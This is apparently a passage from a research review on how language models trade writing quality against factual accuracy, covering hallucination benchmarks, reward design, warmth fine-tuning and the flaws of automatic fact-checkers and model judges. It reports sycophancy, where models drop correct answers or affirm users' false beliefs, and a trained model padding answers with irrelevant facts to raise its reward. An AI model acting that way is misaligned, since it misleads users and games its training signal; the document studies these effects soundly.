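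The most recent figures come from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, with instructions to use only the article itself. Another model then flags the summaries it judges to be unfaithful.

When Vectara introduced the current set of articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. The gap remained in March 2026. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports Vectara rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Lenz, a site that checks claims, lists 5.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and Amazon's Nova Micro.

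These results don't establish that larger models drift more from the source, because they don't compare models within a family and the developers don't publish the models' sizes. Lenz also lists 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the largest open models.

Training for reasoning may explain much of what looks like an effect of scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 are about the same size, but on Vectara's test V3.2 came close to the lowest hallucination rate, while R1's rate was above 10%. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and so are several of the other large models that did badly.

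The detector also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested many detection methods against human labels, and none of the existing ones reached an average accuracy of 78% (with faithful and unfaithful summaries weighted equally).

Their human labels cover 750 summaries, chosen because detectors disagreed about them. The most serious problem was a contradiction or an unsupported claim in 396 summaries, and a detail that was true but not in the article in only 84. Corrections like the one from 50 deaths to 30 therefore seem to be a small part of the problem, at least in the ten models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier.

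Within one family, a larger model can also hallucinate less. *HalluHard*, a test that includes tasks where models must support their answers with citations, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated less than GPT-5 mini, which hallucinated less than GPT-5 nano. But the results also depend on what a model knows or can find, so they don't isolate how closely it follows a document the user supplies.

Large models drift from their sources, but there is no good evidence that they generally do so more than small ones. The best evidence that greater size makes a model less faithful comes from two unusual situations, when the source contradicts what the model learned in training and when the model has only a compressed version of the source. A user who wants an ordinary summary of an article on the Vasa can't count on a larger model to be more faithful. Telling the model to keep the article's figures, even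 if they look wrong, may help more than switching to another model.

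## Why models of similar size strike different balances

Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B have the same number of parameters, but QwQ had extra training in reasoning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) gave both models six sets of prompts that call for long answers. QwQ's answers contained an average of 27.3 true claims, compared with 21.9 for Qwen 2.5, and a model judge preferred them 68% of the time. But only 38.3% of QwQ's claims were true, compared with 51.4% of Qwen 2.5's. A rough calculation from the results on each set suggests that QwQ made about 28 more claims per answer, but only about five more true ones.

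DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a similar pair, with 671 billion parameters each. R1, the reasoning model, had lower precision than V3 (44.7% against 55.0%). It also gave fewer true claims (27.0 against 30.7), so it lost detail as well as precision, whereas QwQ lost precision but gained detail. The judge still preferred R1's answers 55% of the time.

Size can't explain either difference, so post-training probably does, as with the two versions of GPT-4o in the persuasion experiments. Chen and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning mostly rewards correct answers in mathematics and coding and neglects factual accuracy.

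### What raters reward

A rater who compares answers for post-training can quickly see that one is thorough, confident and friendly, but checking its claims is slow. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that having people check one long answer costs four dollars.

Suppose a rater gives one point for every claim that looks true and takes off c points for every false claim he catches, and that he catches a share d of the false ones. Adding a claim with probability p of being true raises the expected score when

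p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + c))

If the rater catches every false claim, d is 1 and the threshold is c/(1 + c), as before. With c at 5, a claim has to be at least 83% likely to be true to be worth including. A rater who catches half of the false claims lowers the threshold to 67%, and one who catches a fifth lowers it to 17%. In the earlier example with six claims, these three raters would give the highest expected scores to texts with three, four and six claims respectively. The third rater dislikes errors as much as the first, but training on his ratings would produce longer texts with more errors.

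Raters also favor answers that agree with them. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, cite an earlier finding that matching the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model puts agreeing with a user ahead of telling the truth.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to adopt a friendly tone can make it less accurate, even though the tone doesn't require any false claims. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer. They told it to use empathy, reassurance and an informal style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B,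 Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

All five made more errors afterwards. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35% on these tests.

Adding a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs changed the gap between the warm and original models:

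| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" | 11.0 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

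The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. That range presumably applies to the conditions and models with the largest losses.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth in human writing often goes with avoiding contradiction, and that fine-tuning strengthens this link. This explanation fits the results for false beliefs, but it fits the TriviaQA results less well, because the warm models made more errors even on plain questions that contained nothing to contradict.

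The claim-count view doesn't explain the loss either, because the warm replies were shorter than the originals, at 734 characters against 877, and adjusting for length lowered the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The models' general capability, measured by exam questions and mathematics problems, also hardly changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the exam questions.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. This comparison rules out the fine-tuning procedure itself as the cause, though the cold and warm replies may also differ in ways other than warmth, such as how directly they answer. Prompting the models to be warm also tended to raise errors, but less consistently.

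*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025 preprint) did not rate whether the warm replies were better written, and warmth is only one part of how a text reads. Its tests also scored answers to single questions, which can miss errors in details the model added. In one example, the warm Qwen model correctly replied that Yves Saint Laurent was born in Algeria, but added the "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He grew up in Algeria.

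All the models in the study, from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, lost accuracy, so greater size doesn't prevent the loss. GPT-4o lost much less than Qwen-32B in the worst conditions, but it could only be fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, with a different procedure, so its size may not explain the difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues don't rule out making a model warm without this effect. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Neither idea has been tested on these models.

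### Rewarding facts, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues tried a joint reward of this kind for long factual answers. In reinforcement learning, the formula for the score determines what the model learns. Theirs was

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in an answer, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the last. B is meant to keep answers relevant. It is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

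The first term already discourages very short answers. An answer whose only claim is true scores just 1/2, while an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 10/11, or about 0.91.

The weight on detail, λ, can determine which of two answers scores higher. For example, one answer might make ten claims, all true, and another 50 claims, 40 of them true. Ignoring B and using natural logarithms, the short answer scores 0.93 and the long one 0.82 when λ is 0.01, but they score 1.15 and 1.16 when λ is 0.1. The detail term counts only true claims, but if λ is high enough, the gain from 30 more true claims outweighs the penalty for ten false ones.

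Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the reward. These are averages over the six sets of prompts:

| Reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
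| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the model got good scores by padding its answers. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This is why the reward for precision and detail gave the best precision in the table but the lowest share of preferred answers.

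Precision, the number of true claims and the judge's preference all rose when the relevance term was included. The original model must have been well below its tradeoff curve, since the same 8 billion parameters could produce 23% more true claims and half as many unsupported ones. This supports the view that a good method can avoid the loss. Oddly, the version that Chen and colleagues present as their main result gives no weight to detail.

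Raising the weight on detail from 0 to 0.1 added about 15 true claims and 6 unsupported ones to each answer. Precision fell by only one point, but the judge now preferred the original model's answers more than half the time.

Two other ways of training the same model gave different balances. Fine-tuning it on the most precise of its own sampled answers raised precision to 55.9% but cut true claims to 17.5. Further training on pairs of answers, with the more precise one marked as better, raised precision to 67.8%, about the same as in the main result, but the judge preferred those answers only 37.8% of the time.

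The judge compared helpfulness, which includes content as well as prose, and the study had no human raters. Chen and colleagues also checked claims with the same general method in training and in the final test, so the model may have learned some of that method's quirks. In the biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, which still left more than half of the claims unsupported.

Other researchers have chosen quite different rewards:

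- *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer 1 point if the evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which compares this reward with that of Chen and colleagues, describes it as sparse but robust.
- *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a score from a model of human preferences, to keep answers readable, and a penalty for length.
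- *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a score for factual correctness with a penalty, which is 1 for an answer with no extra details, 0.5 for one with some relevant additions and 0 for a "rich and comprehensive" one.

The all-or-nothing reward disadvantages long answers, because each extra claim is another chance to lose the reward. To limit such side effects, the method also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. A penalty for answers without extra details has the opposite effect, since a bare account of the Vasa would receive the full penalty and a richly detailed one none. Developers who start from the same model but choose different rewards will therefore get different balances between writing quality and accuracy.

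### How instruction tuning changes the effect of size

Models can also lose accuracy by abandoning correct answers under social pressure. De Marez and colleagues studied this in 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Some were *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, and others had gone through *instruction tuning*, which here means the developer's whole post-training process.

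Each question had two options, the true answer a and a plausible false one b. The researchers kept only questions for which a model preferred the true answer, and measured the strength of that preference as

S = log P(a) − log P(b)

They then added a sentence in favour of the false answer and measured S again. They call the original S the *truth margin*, and the model switches to the false answer when the added sentence lowers S by more than this margin. For example, a model that gives the true answer a probability of 90% and the false one 10% has a margin of 2.2. A sentence that lowers S by 3 takes S to −0.8, which leaves the true answer with 31%.

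Averaged over all the models, an expert's endorsement of the false answer changed the choice 55% of the time, and a random person's did so 46% of the time. The choice changed 47% of the time when the user was "very sure" of the false answer and 17% of the time when the user was "very unsure". Statements that didn't endorse an answer, such as "I am a professor", had almost no effect.

Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to pressure in 17 of 23 pairs of a base model and its tuned version, when each model was compared under the kind of pressure that worked best on it. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among the pairs below 7 billion parameters, tuning typically raised the rate of switching by 42 points where it hurt and lowered it by 9 where it helped.

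The difference comes mostly from the truth margin. Instruction tuning raised it by a median of 10.75, which multiplies the odds in favour of the true answer by about 47,000. Tuning didn't detectably reduce the push relative to the spread of a model's margins, and in models of up to 2 billion parameters the push grew. Small models therefore became easier to move despite gaining a modest margin, while large models gained enough margin to withstand the push.

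Size mattered more after instruction tuning. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the truth margin rose by a median of 2.9 for base models and 7.7 for instruction-tuned ones. Larger instruction-tuned models also switched less often, but base models showed no clear trend. Whether a study finds that scale helps could therefore depend on which kind of model it tests.

These were all two-option questions, so the results are not direct evidence about prose, but they do show how hard it is to attribute differences between models to size alone. The warmth experiments make this harder still, because fine-tuning on fewer than 4,000 friendly replies made even large instruction-tuned models more likely to accept false beliefs.

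Some developers try to make models less overconfident, which De Marez and colleagues say could create a new tradeoff. Confidence in the true answer protects a model from pressure, so a model that expresses more doubt might be easier to talk out of the truth, even if it is better calibrated. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

### Ranking models with and without a test of accuracy

Because post-training varies so much, a ranking of models by creativity may reward those that make up the most facts. CREATE, a test by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), makes this visible because it can score the same answers with or without requiring them to be true.

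The model has to connect two things through as many different chains of facts as it can. In one question, it has to link the racing driver Sebastian Vettel to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A good chain is that Vettel drove for Scuderia Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner.

The score for a set of chains U, with an accuracy threshold t, is

s(U, t) = max over orderings of Σ γ^(i−1) × [q(u_i) > t] × σ(u_i) × min d(u_i, u_j)

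Here u_i is the chain in position i, and the parts work as follows:

- q is the share of the chain's facts that are true. The square bracket is 1 if q is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so a chain that fails earns nothing.
- σ is how specific the chain's weakest link is, from 1 to 5. A link that at most ten people or things could share scores 5, and one that 5,000 or more could share scores 1. Having the same stepfather is a stronger link than having the same nationality.
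- d is how different the chain is from the most similar chain before it, from 0 to 1. The first chain gets 1.
- γ is the user's patience. At 0.9, the second chain counts for 90% of its value and the third for 81%.

Suppose a model gives three chains, with specificities of 5, 4 and 4. The first contains a false fact, and the other two are true but resemble each other, with a distance of 0.5. Without a threshold, the score is 5 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 × 0.5, or 10.2. If every fact must be true, the first chain doesn't count and the score is 4 + 0.9 × 4 × 0.5, or 5.8.

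Here are the results for six models, with γ at 0.9:

| Model | No accuracy test | Every fact must be true | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.30 | 13.41 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.70 | 10.41 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 16.92 | 9.05 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort tested | 15.12 | 10.01 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.89 | 8.73 | 37% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think (open) | 9.55 | 5.52 | 42% |

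Sonnet 4.6 led when chains with false facts counted, and GPT-5.5 scored 18.02. When every fact had to be true, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were the top two, with no significant difference between them at a patience of 1. The open models fell sharply under this requirement, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 overtook gpt-oss-120b.

A ranking of model families therefore depends on how much falsehood the score tolerates and which model represents each family. When every fact had to be true, Anthropic's models scored from 5.30 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13.41 for Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than the older Gemini 3 Pro partly because it hesitated to give answers that might be false. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute Opus 4.7's low score to its tendency to stop thinking too soon. Neither tendency has much to do with how inventive a model could be.

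The strict scores are probably too low, because the model that checked the facts rejected many true ones. On 346 facts that one of the researchers had checked by hand, it rejected 94% of the false facts but also 23% of the true ones. If these errors are independent, a chain of three true facts passes less than half the time. Longer chains pass even less often, which may explain some of Gemini 3 Pro's loss, since its chains averaged more than four facts. Chain length doesn't explain the loss of gpt-oss-120b, whose chains had about three.

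### The same prompt in different models

Models also differ in how much they gain from prompts meant to improve their output, just as LLaMA and Mistral models responded differently to the methods that Banerjee and colleagues tested. Wadhwa and colleagues tried several prompts and scored only chains in which every fact was true. Adding "Be creative" raised GPT-4.1's score from 9.39 to 9.94 and left GPT-5-mini's almost unchanged, at 8.54 and 8.56. Asking for a probability with each chain, as in verbalized sampling, lowered GPT-4.1's score by a third but GPT-5-mini's by only 12%. Both scores fell mainly because the models gave fewer chains.

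Stories may show the same pattern. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave two prompts to GPT-4, Vicuna-33B and three sizes of Llama 2. One prompt described an experienced writer for the model to imitate, and the other had the model sketch the characters before writing. Five students rated the stories for empathy, engagement, emotional effect, authenticity and complexity. GPT-4's stories beat popular stories from Reddit on empathy and complexity and matched them on the rest. A model that already writes that well has less to gain from a better prompt, so a prompt that helps Llama-2-70B won't necessarily help GPT-4. If the prompt lowers both models' accuracy by the same amount, the weaker writer gains more quality for that loss.

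## Can the measurements create or hide a tradeoff?

Most studies of the tradeoff use programs to score accuracy, quality or both. These programs make mistakes, and the mistakes can differ between vivid and plain text. If a checker wrongly rejects more true claims in a story than in a plain account, the story will seem less accurate even when it isn't. If the checker misses invented claims in the story, the results won't show a real loss of accuracy.

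### From a text to a score

The usual way to score the accuracy of a long text has five steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Keep the claims that someone could check.
3. Look for evidence about each one.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports it.
5. Combine the verdicts into one score.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a version without step 2 that many later studies adopted. For a text with a set of claims A and a source of knowledge C, the score is

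f = (1/|A|) × Σ [a is supported by C]

The sum runs over all claims a in A, and the bracket is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The formula measures factual precision, and the original study used Wikipedia as the source. Every claim has equal weight, so "the Vasa was a ship" counts as much as a claim about how many people died.

A model's FActScore is the fraction of facts in each response that a reference source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers. A model therefore isn't penalized for refusing to answer or for writing only one safe sentence. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies in the study, which presumably helped it reach its score of 58%.

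SAFE, the checker from Wei and colleagues' LongFact study, does penalise short texts. A language model splits the text into claims, rewrites vague ones so that "he" becomes a name, drops those it considers irrelevant and searches Google for the rest. SAFE then takes the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R at a fixed budget K:

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), where R = min(supported claims / K, 1)

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps this formula and the Google searches but extracts only verifiable claims about real events or states. It sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models it compares.

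Here are the scores for the two Vasa texts and a third that makes only three claims, all true:

| Text | True claims | FActScore | F1@5 | F1@10 | F1@14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three safe claims | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Plain account | 7 of 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Story | 12 of 14 | 86% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

FActScore gives the three safe claims and the plain account the same score, while F1@K always ranks the three claims last. But whether the plain account beats the story on F1@K depends on K. Since K depends on which models are being compared, adding a few wordy ones could move the story into first place even if neither text changes.

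When Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies, the original model's F1@K fell from 0.44 with K at 5 to 0.33 with K at 29. Papers also define K differently, so two papers can both report a "VeriScore" but calculate it differently. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which can't be higher than the median number of extracted claims.

### Metaphors, dialogue and trivial claims

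Splitting plain text into claims works well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 factual answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense out of context.

Figures of speech are harder. Song and colleagues cite an answer that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. SAFE extracted the comparison as a claim, which no search result is likely to support. If a checker treated a simile in the Vasa story this way, the story's precision would fall from 12/14 (86%) to 12/15 (80%).

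Human checkers have similar trouble. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported in text from PerplexityAI, a search-based system. Five were subjective, such as praise for an actor's "heroic" achievements.

VeriScore avoids much of this. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. But it leaves out fiction, which creates the opposite risk. It found only 0.03 claims per sentence in creative stories, compared with 2.08 in biographies. That is sensible for fiction, but a history of the Vasa with invented dialogue looks a lot like fiction too. If the king stands on the quay and mutters that the ship will never float, VeriScore might skip the line, while a reader comes away believing that the king was there. If it skipped the claims about both the king and the band, the story would score 12/12.

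Storytellers also connect facts, and they can connect true facts wrongly. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that merges two men named Dick Hanley, one a swimmer and the other from American football. The man it describes never existed, but the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim about one of the two real men.

Keeping the connection in the claim causes a different problem, because the connection is hard to verify. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A search may confirm the victory and the reputation, but it will rarely confirm that one solidified the other. A checker will often reject such claims even when they are true, and narratives contain many of them.

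Trivial claims can inflate the scores of plain texts. SAFE has extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim, and VeriScore has credited one biography separately for calling its subject "a community leader" and "an community leader". Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *CORE* that models trained to generate repetitive or obvious claims can easily exceed 80% precision without producing anything of substance.

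Their remedy is a filter that gives each claim c a weight,

w(c) = min over h of −log p(c | h)

where the h are statements that are obvious for the topic, such as that the subject of a biography is a person. A claim with a probability of 99% given the obvious has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. The filter then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. The date on which the Vasa sank would survive, and "the Vasa was a ship" would count for almost nothing.

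Without such a filter, a dull text padded with trivial facts can look more accurate than a lively one that says something new in each sentence.

### Missing and misleading evidence

A checker usually can't distinguish a false claim from a true one that it can't confirm. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported. In this sample, 94% of the claims it would count as unsupported were undecided.

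Missing evidence probably affects vivid texts more, because they use details that few pages mention. Some of the lower precision of longer and richer texts may therefore come from missing evidence rather than from errors.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the source used to check claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia alone instead of the web, the original model's precision dropped from 35% to 14%.

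Evidence can also mislead a checker into accepting a falsehood. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), four models judged whether claims were true. Without any report supporting a claim, they accepted at most 1% of the claims. After reading one false report about an invented person, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% and phi4 accepted 21%. With three reprints of the report, they accepted 71% and 90%. A colourful legend that websites copy from each other might pass a fact-check in the same way.

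Even with the right evidence, checkers are wrong more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. Two of Amatya's co-authors labelled 300 claims using the same search results as VeriScore. Among the claims they agreed on, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held for all the biographies, the original model's precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the 300 claims included more irrelevant ones than usual, and the rates exclude claims on which the two people disagreed.

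An automatic checker's error can depend on which system wrote the text. One checker that Min and colleagues tested, a small Llama model given passages from Wikipedia, overestimated ChatGPT's precision by 17 points and PerplexityAI's by 0.1, so comparing the two systems by its scores would be misleading. Comparing two prompts could be just as misleading if they make one model write as differently as those two systems do.

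### Detectors that flag good retelling

Argese and colleagues examined this problem directly in stories that a model had written from scientific papers. A good story for lay readers simplifies the paper, adds background and uses analogies, so it should differ from its source. They ran six detectors on the same stories and inspected the results by hand:

| Detector | What it flags | What went wrong |
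|---|---|---|
| Capitalised words | Capitalised words missing from the paper | Flagged "AI" where the paper had "artificial intelligence" |
| Named entities | People and organisations missing from the paper | Missed false scientific claims and invented datasets |
| MIRAGE | Ideas that change or vanish when a model rewrites the passage several times | Flagged analogies and simpler wording |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | Anything the model considers unsupported | Missed invented affiliations and flagged names that were in the paper |
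| GPT-5.1 as a judge | Anything the model considers unsupported | Closer to human judgement, but flagged harmless background |
| Hybrid | Names, acronyms and numbers with no support in similar sentences of the paper | Mostly flagged faithful rewording, and still missed some errors |

They give no error rates, so it is hard to say how much worse one detector was than another, but several penalised the things that make a paper readable for outsiders. Making the hybrid less strict would lead it to accept more good rewording but also more errors, and no setting worked reliably.

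Argese and colleagues chose the named-entity detector because it was the most stable, and made it one part of a combined measure:

StoryScore = 0.3 × (share of the paper's words that the story uses) + 0.2 × (similarity in meaning) + 0.2 × (absence of leftover instructions) + 0.1 × (match with the planned section titles) + 0.1 × (lack of repetition) + 0.1 × (share of names that appear in the paper)

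Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. The last part gets only a tenth of the weight because the detectors were very poor, so a story in which every person and organisation is invented can still score 0.9.

A combined score like this can hide a tradeoff. On 76 stories, fine-tuning the model raised the average StoryScore from 0.560 to 0.787, and the new stories were more readable on manual inspection. But the share of names in the stories that did not appear in the paper rose from 4.3% to 7.5%. That might be a small loss of faithfulness in return for better writing, or just noise in the detector. The rise isn't visible in the total score, and nearly nine tenths of the improvement in that score came from removing leftover instructions, such as "do not" lists, from the text.

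### Similar accuracy, different errors

Researchers often choose a checker by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) shows how much this average can conceal. It tests five checkers on 14 datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim.

Two of the best checkers were GPT-4 Turbo, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.2%, and the much smaller Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, with 77.4%. For each of them, the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it rejected differed by more than 20 points on half of the datasets. On one collection of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted roughly 53% and rejected roughly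 68%. At those rates, if 80% of the claims in a text had support, its measured precision would be about 64% with GPT-4 Turbo and about 49% with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

The two also disagreed about which claims were wrong. On 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one were flagged by both.

The checkers also relied on shared wording, which is more worrying for studies of style. They tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the document heavily. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of the document's words. Both mistakes will therefore favour a plain summary that stays close to its source over a story, because the checkers will miss more of the summary's errors and reject more of the story's true claims.

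Another weakness of checkers that cut long documents into pieces is that they are more likely to reject a claim if it draws on distant parts of the document. A storyteller might make such a claim when connecting the Vasa's construction with its sinking.

Measurement error can also distort comparisons of model size. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the remaining errors of systems with about 7 billion parameters by 7.3 points and those of larger systems by only 0.8. A study that relied on its estimates would have overstated the larger models' advantage by about 6 points.

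These checkers are old, and newer ones may be better on average. But Amatya and colleagues found lopsided results for VeriScore in an October 2026 audit, so the problem remains.

### A tradeoff that isn't there

Suppose a plain account and a story each make true claims 90% of the time. A checker wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims in the plain account but 12% of those in the story, perhaps because the story paraphrases more. It wrongly accepts 20% of the false claims in both. If p is the true precision, r the share of true claims that the checker rejects and a the share of false claims that it accepts, the measured precision is

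m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The first two rows of the table show the result. The third shows a story that really is less accurate, scored by a checker that misses more of its inventions:

| Text | True precision | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain account | 90% | 5% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Equally accurate story | 90% | 12% | 20% | 81.2% |
| Less accurate story | 85% | 5% | 45% | 87.5% |

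The equally accurate story appears to lose 6.3 points and the less accurate one none. The error rates are invented but plausible, since GPT-4 Turbo accepted 47% of the unsupported claims in the expert questions.

A false gap of 6.3 points is about as large as the 6-point loss of faithfulness that Same and colleagues found in book highlights on broad topics, but much too small to explain the 28-point drop in Grok-3's accuracy when Hackenburg and colleagues asked for more evidence.

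If the error rates are known, anyone can work backwards:

p = (m − a)/(1 − r − a)

For the equally accurate story, the correction gives (0.812 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.12 − 0.20), or 90%. This works only if the error rates are measured on stories. Someone who measured them on plain text and used them for both would get 90% for the plain account and 82% for the story, widening the false gap from 6 points to 8.

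### What model judges like

Errors in the quality score can also create or hide a tradeoff. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by language models. Human readers and a model judge rated each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without information about who wrote it.

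The readers saw little difference, rating the models' stories significantly higher on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The judge rated the models' stories higher on all 11, and gave every one of those stories full marks for creativity, originality, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency and value. If a researcher used this judge to compare a model's plain and vivid stories, both might get full marks even if one were better.

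For the stories by people, the judge's ratings varied more but still agreed poorly with the readers'. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings, was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise, and highest for elaboration, at 0.31. Elaboration also best predicted the judge's creativity ratings, while the readers' ratings of creativity depended more on novelty, surprise and value.

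A judge's preference for detail matters for the claim-count view. If a judge scores writing quality partly by how much detail a text contains, adding claims will raise the score and often lower precision. The results would then show a tradeoff between quality and accuracy even if human readers thought the longer text was no better written.

Simple formulas do no better than the judge. Tutone and colleagues also measured how far apart in meaning a story's sentences were, and this correlated weakly and negatively with the readers' creativity ratings. The surprise score that Glazer and colleagues used is a very similar measure, so readers probably would not have enjoyed their steered models' stories any more.

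Some of a judge's biases come from its training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training and had each version compare pairs of stories. Post-training made the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order. It hardly increased their preference for predictable prose, even though the models' own stories had become more predictable.

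The wording of the question affected the results. One of the trained judges preferred a story with its words in random order to the original 87% of the time when asked which text was "more creative", but every judge passed the same test when asked which was "better".

Model judges still have some use. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, they rank story-writing systems much as people do but are weaker at judging individual stories. Human experts also reached only moderate agreement with each other when they applied one set of creative-writing tests (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

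Judges seem to be more reliable when the questions are concrete. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge labelled properties such as genre, tone and whether a story was complete. It agreed with people on 89.9% of the labels, while people agreed with each other on 91.6%. But a judge that labels these properties accurately may still be unable to tell whether a story is good.

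### Do judges reward confident invention?

A judge of prose usually can't look anything up, so it can't tell that the Vasa's four sails are real and the king on the quay is invented. Both details make the scene more specific. An invented detail can increase four properties that, according to *JudgeProfile* (2026), predict whether a model judge will prefer a text. The judges apparently chose the more assertive text in about 65% of comparisons, the more specific or more vivid one in about 64%, and the wordier one in 59%.

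Confident wording affects the scores models give, even when the content stays much the same. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models grading job interviews gave confident answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), the confidence of the wording also had a large effect on the scores AI reviewers gave research papers. Whether the English seemed native had no effect, so the reviewers weren't simply reacting to any change of style.

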